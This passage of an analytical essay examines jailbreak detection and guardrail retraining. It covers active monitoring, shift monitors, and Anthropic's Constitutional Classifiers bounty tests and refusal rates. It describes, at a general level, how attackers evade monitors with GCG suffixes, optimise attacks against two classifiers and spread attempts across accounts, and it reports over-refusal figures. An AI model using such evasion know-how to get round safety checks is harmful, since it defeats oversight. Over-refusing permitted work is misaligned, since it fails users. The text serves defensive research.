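Self-labelling works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. For the others, Piet and colleagues built a second detector, which they call active monitoring. It ignores how a prompt is worded and tests whether it makes a model misbehave:

1. A moderation tool checks the chatbot's answer. The process continues only if the answer looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the prompt into a reusable template and the harmful question inside it.
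3. The detector puts ten other harmful questions into the template, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to Mistral.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the detector classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

The variety of questions matters because a model sometimes answers the original question again instead of the new one. All ten answers then contain the same kind of harm, so the detector correctly classifies the template as not universal.

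At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, mainly because its first step discards failed ones. The weekly detector missed 0.2% at the same false positive rate. Unlike active monitoring, it can also block a prompt before the chatbot answers.

The ranking reversed on two automated attacks absent from the data. GCG adds a string of apparently meaningless characters to a request, and AutoDAN generates more readable text. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 79% for GCG and 51% for AutoDAN, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%.

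Even on the original data, active monitoring caught about 43% of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed. Analysts could use these jailbreaks to correct the training labels, which would give the detector examples it could not have labelled correctly itself.

### Nobody in the data faced the detector

Piet and colleagues never deployed either detector against the people whose prompts they collected. They could not have, because the last prompt dates from December 2023 and the underlying model, Llama 3.2, came out in 2024.

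The drift in the data therefore has other causes. Piet and colleagues attribute part of it to the companies behind the chat models, which trained their models to resist known jailbreaks and so pushed people towards new ones. Changes in which jailbreaks are popular also contribute, and they affect the reconstructed jailbreaks directly through the votes.

When researchers replay old prompts, the detector they test this week does not affect next week's prompts. The prompts' sensitivity to the detector is therefore zero in the replay, whatever it would have been in deployment. With zero sensitivity, the stable detector is also the Stackelberg leader's optimal detector, so researchers cannot use these data to choose between the two theories.

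The fixed detector grew less confident about jailbreaks over the months, as it might have if attackers had been adapting to it. A similar decline in a live system is therefore not enough to show evasion.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, give a way to combine both sources of change. In round t, the data follow

D_t(θ) = (1 − α)D(θ) + αP_t

where D(θ) is the usual response to the classifier, P_t is data that change for outside reasons, and α is the share of the outside part. Under the assumptions of the original convergence theorem, a round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most

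(1 − α) × εβ/γ

The limit on the sensitivity ε is therefore γ/(β(1 − α)). Outside data make retraining less likely to cycle or diverge, but they also move the stable point, and the accumulated excess loss depends on the total distance it moves.

The replay corresponds to α = 1, except that Piet and colleagues also kept the older data. When α = 1, retraining cannot cycle, and its main error comes from changes since the last update. The drift was slow enough that, in the final month, a detector retrained monthly did as well as one retrained weekly. This supports regular retraining against slow drift, but not the claim that retraining would settle against attackers who respond to it.

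In a live system, α may be high because most users are not attackers. If one prompt in a thousand comes from someone who reacts to the guardrail, 1 − α is 0.001. A company that trains on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts raises 1 − α to about 0.5 and loses most of the protection a high α provides.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, come closer to observing how attackers respond. In the dated WildChat conversations, the chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which they attribute to model updates. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages hardly changed. They conclude that jailbreaking is not an endless arms race.

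That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The update affected the chat model rather than a separate guardrail, and no comparable group of users kept the old model. Toxicity and complexity are also crude measures. A user could respond to the update by replacing a failed role-play template with another of similar length and tone, and neither measure would detect the change.

### Estimating sensitivity from logs

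A company that runs a guardrail has the records that Piet and colleagues lacked. It knows when it deployed each version and which prompts followed. To compare prompts from different periods, it should label them all with the same fixed classifier or the same human reviewers. The current guardrail is unsuitable because its scores for the same prompt change with every update.

The simplest method compares how much attacks change over two periods of equal length, one just after an update and one without an update. Attacks change even without an update, so the company subtracts the second period's change from the first's and divides the result by the size of the update. With a neural guardrail, it can measure that size by the change in the guardrail's scores on a fixed set of prompts rather than in its weights, which attackers never see.

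This comparison can be misleading because companies often update a guardrail in response to a new jailbreak that is spreading, so the weeks after an update are unusual. Giving a random half of accounts the new version four weeks before the rest solves much of this problem, because outside events affect both halves.

In this invented example, a company updates its guardrail for group A but not yet for group B, and the update raises the average score of role-play prompts by 0.20.

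| Invented data | Group A (updated) | Group B (not yet updated) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that use role-play, before | 60% | 60% |
| Attacks that use role-play, four weeks later | 36% | 52% |
| Change | −24 points | −8 points |

Group B shows that role-play would have declined even without the update. The remaining 16 points of the decline are the response to the update, so the estimated sensitivity is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. Without group B, the company would have calculated 0.24/0.20 = 1.2. If the limit γ/β is 1, the first estimate is below it and the second is above it.

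Even the better estimate needs a lot of data. With 400 labelled attacks per group, the 95% margin of error on the 16 points is about 7 points, so the sensitivity could be between 0.46 and 1.14. The company would need about 1,200 attacks per group to be 95% confident that the sensitivity is below 1. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, each group would need about 1.2 million prompts to include that many.

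The estimate is also a lower bound, because sensitivity is a maximum over all possible updates and the company has observed only one update and one feature. Attackers may have changed their prompts in ways this feature doesn't capture, and they might react more strongly to a different update. The convergence theorem requires an upper bound on sensitivity, so the company can use its logs to show that the theorem's condition fails, but not that it holds.

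Contact between the groups causes further errors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised experiment that used a browser extension to measure how the position of search results affects clicks. They link such effects to a platform's power over its users by assuming that users do not influence one another. Jailbreakers share prompts, so techniques invented in response to group A's guardrail soon appear in group B, which makes the estimate too low. Attackers might also open accounts in both groups and use whichever has the weaker guardrail. This would make the groups differ even if nobody rewrote a prompt, and the difference would vanish once everyone had the update. Staggering the update by region or product could reduce both problems, but the groups would be less alike to begin with.

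Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a company that tries a model on some users first, such as a navigation app that tests new route predictions in one city. The share of test users who change their behavior serves as an estimate for the whole population. For a guardrail, that share would show how many attackers respond but not how much they change their attacks. It would also give equal weight to a skilled attacker who invents a technique and someone who copies it.

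*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) goes further by alternating the predictions. Its test divides the data into groups, assigns each group a fixed prediction regardless of the truth, and swaps the predictions after a set period. If the data repeatedly change with the predictions, the predictions are probably the cause. On simulated data, the test usually detected strong responses and was mostly robust to drift from other causes, although it gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs.

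A guardrail could not follow this procedure literally, because it would have to let known attacks through. A company could instead alternate between two versions that are both good enough to deploy. Rare attacks would remain a problem, because the test failed on a credit card dataset in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the smaller class.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also found that responses become undetectable once the system reaches a stable state, because the data stop changing. If the log shows no shifts, attackers may be ignoring the guardrail, or the attackers and the guardrail may have reached a stable state. To find out which, the company has to change the guardrail and see whether the attacks change too.

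### Settling, cycling or searching

The company can check for convergence more directly by tracking a series of updates than by estimating ε. It needs to measure the size of each shift and the distance between the current attacks and those from two updates earlier. The next table continues the invented example, with outside drift already removed, and gives both measurements as the percentage of attacks that have changed technique.

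| Invented pattern | Shift after each of four updates | Distance from two updates earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Settling | 16, 8, 4, 2 | 8, 4, 2 |
| Cycling | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Open-ended search | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 32, 32, 32 |

In the first row, the share of role-play might go from 60% to 44%, then to 52%, 48% and 50%. The shifts alternate in direction, as they do in the one-feature filter when retraining converges, so alternation alone doesn't indicate cycling. In the second row, the share alternates between 60% and 44%. In the third, attackers switch to new techniques each time and never return to old ones.

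Shifts can shrink for other reasons, such as smaller updates by the company or attackers moving to another company's model. Keeping some users on an old guardrail throughout would help rule these out, but that guardrail would have known weaknesses.

The Stackelberg model can be checked on the same logs. If attackers best-respond, as the model assumes, their new prompts should score lower on the new guardrail than their old ones would have, and the difference should be larger in the updated group than in the other. If the prompts change but don't get past the guardrail more easily, the attackers are not best-responding, though a response map may still describe their behavior.

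### How many prompts a monitor needs

An automatic monitor could detect such shifts. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested one that compares a guardrail's scores on the latest 100 or 200 prompts with its scores on an equal number from the start of the stream. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores exceeds a threshold. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, mostly harmful.

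With a window of 100, the monitor needed 39.7 prompts on average to detect the change. The delay depended on the guardrail and the type of prompt. Across both window sizes, the monitor needed about 70 prompts to detect a switch to paraphrased harmful requests when the guardrail was Llama Guard 3, but only 28 for requests with GCG suffixes. For DeBERTa, a much smaller classifier, the figures were 28 and 37. Detection was slowest for Llama Guard 3 with requests in Singlish, at 94 prompts.

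The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 test runs, but Leong counted 106 as failures because the alarm came before the change or because the monitor also raised one on a matching stream without a change. Depending on the guardrail, between 2% and 9.5% of unchanged streams caused a false alarm. At those rates, a service that screens a million prompts a day, or 2,000 such streams, would have at least 40 false alarms daily.

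The short delays come from an extreme case where every prompt after a certain point is of the new kind. In a simulation that mixed new prompts into ordinary traffic, the monitor caught the change in at least 80% of runs only when new prompts made up 20% of the total, and it then took 365 prompts on average. At 12%, it caught the change in 55% of runs and took 1,421 prompts. Another method, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts. Its reliability on varied traffic is unclear, because two runs of the same experiment gave false alarm rates of nearly 100% and 6.6%.

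The monitor also missed attacks designed to fool the guardrail it monitored. Leong tested it on 22 harmful prompts with GCG suffixes that made DeBERTa score them as safe, and it failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. Most of their scores resembled those of harmless prompts. This seriously limits the monitor's use for measuring sensitivity, because attackers who best-respond to a guardrail produce this kind of prompt.

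A second classifier that the attacker has not targeted can help. Of 49 prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe after such an attack, Llama Guard 3's score differed enough from DeBERTa's to raise an alarm on 37, and another small classifier's score did so on 46. But attackers who know about the second classifier can target both. When Leong optimised suffixes against two related classifiers at once, 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe got past both.

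Attacks that make up 0.1% of traffic are far below even the 4% level, so a company would have to monitor confirmed attacks separately. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor for a stream of confirmed attacks. It compares the language model's internal representations of the prompts with those of each known attack method, and raises an alarm only if no single known method explains the recent prompts. The monitor is not meant to raise an alarm when attackers switch from one known method to another, so it could help distinguish a return to old techniques from a search for new ones.

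One version, Persist-3, bases each decision on the last 12 attack prompts and detected 46% of new methods. A version that uses the whole history detected 65%, but older prompts can keep affecting its decisions long after attackers have switched methods. With either version, a long period without alarms is weak evidence that attackers have run out of new methods.

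## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under repeated expert attack

The attackers in Anthropic's published tests of its guardrail, Constitutional Classifiers, faced it directly, knew it was there and could earn money by getting past it, unlike the people in Piet and colleagues' data. The first versions blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic later extended the method to cyberattacks.

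### Written rules and invented attacks

The constitution in the name is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about what users may and may not obtain. For example, the rules on chemistry allow explanations of school experiments and forbid help with buying restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic turns such rules into a guardrail:

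1. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for every category in the rules.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents further attacks.
4. Two classifiers train on the results together with a large stock of harmless text. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

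This is partial anticipation in the Stackelberg sense. Anthropic prepares for attacks it has not yet received, but they are variations on known techniques rather than predicted responses to this particular classifier. To learn how attackers respond to a candidate guardrail, Anthropic pays people to attack it, which amounts to sampling the response map D(θ) at a single θ.

Attackers have to find a good response to the classifiers by trial and error, because they see only replies and refusals. Anthropic's paid attackers knew more than real ones would, because the company described the system's architecture to them and told them which answers were detailed enough to count. A real attacker without expertise could check a set of instructions only by following them.

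### The prototype and the revised version

The prototype's classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model they guarded. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it over two months, and 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. To earn the full $15,000 reward, an attacker had to find one technique that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

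No attacker succeeded. Of 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level of detail, and none contained more than five fully detailed answers. The best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers. In a sample of the attackers' prompts, about 14% obtained a harmful answer from the model with safety training alone, compared with 0.5% from the model with both classifiers.

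The prototype was too strict to use. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service and was expensive to run.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much the partial answers would help someone attempting a process with many steps. They assume that each step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% with a partial one, and that the guarded model gives full answers to 60% of questions and partial answers to the rest. The chance of completing a step is then 0.77 instead of 0.95. Over 50 steps, this makes success about 36,000 times less likely. However, the calculation allows the attacker only one attempt per step. If every failed step could be tried once more with the same odds, success would be about 13 times less likely. The calculation therefore supports the claim that partial jailbreaks are less useful, but not the size of the effect.

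For the revised version, Anthropic trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of permitted topics and narrowed the forbidden content to chemical weapons. Automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased computation by 23.7%.

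No human attackers took part in that test. Sharma and colleagues also chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of the attacks in their collection as possible, which probably makes the result somewhat optimistic.

### Seven days in public

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind the new type of guardrail. Participants tried to get it to answer eight forbidden questions, again about chemical weapons. Anthropic's account of the challenge (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. The guardrail held for five days, but four participants obtained answers to all eight questions on the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a technique that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

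The revised guardrail fell to a universal jailbreak and the prototype did not, but this is little evidence that the revised guardrail was weaker. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, a test of 4,720 hours would find none 28% of the time. The tests also differed in their questions, prizes and participants. An automatic grader gave participants in the public challenge quick feedback, while those in the earlier test submitted reports and could usually retry once.

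Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, so the challenge measured how attackers respond to a fixed guardrail, which is what a Stackelberg leader needs to know. It did not test retraining. Anthropic points out that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update the guardrail after finding a weakness.

### Four systems compared

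Further tests of the revised design showed that a classifier that reads only the answer can miss harm that is clear from the question and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads both. To reduce computation, they first added a lightweight classifier that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final production version, the first check is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity and so needs almost no extra compute.

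Paid attackers tested all four systems. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak gets it to answer all eight. Compute is relative to the older design with two classifiers.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found by paid attackers | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
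|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. The headline figures overstate the change in false refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The production version also refused more traffic than the two systems before it.

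The evidence on robustness is thinner because so few attacks succeeded. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The combined results for the three newer systems are stronger evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate.

Anthropic also changed the test. For the last two systems, it raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave attackers practice questions with grading criteria. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions, which alone could have reduced the number of partial successes people reported. Attackers no longer needed credits to send queries, which may have encouraged them to send more and so lowered the rate per query. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet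 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

This comparison is closer to the Stackelberg model in one respect than ordinary retraining is, because Anthropic observed how attackers responded to several candidate guardrails. It could therefore compare rough estimates of the guardrails' performative risk instead of their performance on old data. But it compared only four candidates, and the production version guarded a different model from the others.

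Some of the attackers' work also went into later training. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, they had to choose attackers whose exchanges had never entered the training data. The best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. The researchers also set the threshold for the two-stage system's first stage so that it flagged the vast majority of earlier internal attacks. Anthropic therefore both anticipates attacks before each release and retrains on what attackers have found.

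### From weapons to cyberattacks

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that extend this work. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they flag a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The figure is not comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests, the classifiers cover many more topics, and Anthropic deliberately made them strict.

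Paid outside attackers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. This is reassuring but limited evidence, since a guardrail for which attackers find one universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours on average would pass a 1,000-hour test about three times in four. Anthropic also acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

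Within three days of the release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, and it imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws in the company's tests, so it judged the jailbreak to be minor. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

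This is retraining in its plainest form, and the 99% measures performance only against the old attack.

Five weeks later, by contrast, the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false refusals, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's system card (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, had a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, but fewer false refusals than Fable 5 had at launch. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the November version keeps strong safeguards for both biology and cybersecurity.

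Anthropic also states in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top level of a scale it proposed in July 2026. The scale combines how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can use it and how easily others can find it. The scale is useful for deciding how urgently to respond, but it does not measure the guardrail alone. If other companies release more capable models, the same jailbreak becomes less severe even though the guardrail has not improved.

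### The price of a jailbreak

Lowering an attack's success rate does not necessarily make the attack take much more effort. An attack that works 4.4% of the time needs about 23 attempts on average to succeed if the attempts are independent, and a program can make 23 attempts in minutes. With a universal jailbreak, most of the effort goes into finding it, which someone has to do only once.

In the test of the production version, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total and found one high-risk vulnerability. The person who found it reported 30 hours of work, but the total matters to attackers who don't know whether they will succeed. In the earlier systems, universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours with two classifiers, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

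Attacks may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks on the older design affected Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

Independent testers report much shorter times than Anthropic's totals. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two unnamed models released six months apart. Xander Davies leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, which needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second. The institute describes this as a 40-fold increase in expert effort. Part of the increase arose because a public attack the team already knew worked on the first model but not the second.

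The time an attack takes also depends on the attacker's goal. For one model, Davies's team needed about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted work on safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. His team had still broken every model it tested.

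More recent results are similar. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT. That attack may not have required a universal jailbreak, and it tested OpenAI's safeguards rather than Anthropic's.

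Seven hours of work by this team and 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak can both be accurate, because a specialist with good tools achieves far more in an hour than a typical participant. In tests of Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system, paid attackers sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the reward programme found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. Results from a large, mixed group are therefore weak evidence about the most capable attackers, whom a guardrail against weapons most needs to stop.

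### Attackers who adapt, and the defences around the classifier

Defences that look strong on fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. For example, in Anthropic's automated test of the revised guardrail, no single disguise worked on all ten questions, but a participant in the public challenge found a universal jailbreak against the same type of guardrail within a week. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that people regularly attack the guardrail, because developers who rely on synthetic tests can end up fitting the guardrail to those tests.

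Anthropic replies that the classifier does not have to withstand every attack. It considers complete robustness probably impossible and aims to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. This aim is close to the deterrence condition in Majumdar and Chavan's model, where a higher search cost can make an attack not worth attempting.

Account bans help because attackers get requests blocked while searching for a jailbreak. Suppose a company investigates every account with at least three blocked requests out of 100. If blocks were independent, an ordinary user with a 0.05% chance of a block per request would reach that limit in about one of every 50,000 sets of 100 requests. An attacker with a 5% chance per request would reach it 88% of the time. In practice, false refusals cluster among people such as biologists and security researchers, so these users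 would face far more investigations than this estimate suggests. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts.

Monitoring after the fact can catch attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and it rewards people who report cybersecurity jailbreaks. It has promised to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them. These measures, like repair in Majumdar and Chavan's model, help less when a single answer causes the harm.

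The third reply is to use several layers, including the model's own safety training, restrictions on who gets access, and classifiers that check one another. An attack has to get past all of them. If two layers each missed 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% would get through both. Real layers tend to miss some of the same attacks, so the benefit is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This helps explain why combining a probe with a classifier worked best in their tests.

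These replies are reasonable, but the published tests mostly cover the classifiers without the bans and monitoring. The paid attackers could keep trying after hundreds of refusals, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. The combined defence might be much stronger than the classifier figures suggest, but nobody has measured by how much.

All the layers also depend on the software that runs them. During the prototype test, one apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let part of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it. A larger failure involved no jailbreak. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Both theories assume that attackers face the classifier the defender chose.

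### Does the series converge?

Two systems from 2026, the exchange classifier and the two-stage system, had almost the same rate of vulnerabilities (0.0089 and 0.0088 per 1,000 queries) and refused almost the same share of traffic (0.038% and 0.036%). This similarity may be a coincidence rather than a sign that retraining was approaching a stable point, because Anthropic had changed the classifiers, questions and rewards between the two tests. In the next version, Anthropic replaced the first stage with a different kind of classifier, mainly to save computing power.

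Later changes were larger. The rules expanded from weapons to cyberattacks and copying, and the company tightened the cybersecurity classifier in June and loosened the biology safeguards in August. Anthropic was responding to different problems in different subjects, and there is no sign that attackers caused these changes by returning to old methods, as they do in the one-feature filter. More capable models also changed how much harm a missed attack could do. In the theory's terms, the loss function changed along with θ, so the stable point would have moved even if attackers had not adapted.

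Davies reports that his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, and he expects this to continue. This resembles the open-ended search in Majumdar and Chavan's model more than settling or cycling. The rising effort needed for an attack is compatible with all three patterns, since attackers can need more time for each new technique and still never run out of techniques.

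Anthropic could test for convergence by keeping the rules, questions, rewards and guarded model fixed for several rounds and running each round's attacks against every version of the guardrail. The results would help distinguish settling from cycling and from an open-ended search. In cycling, old attacks work again on newer versions of the guardrail, which doesn't happen in an open-ended search.
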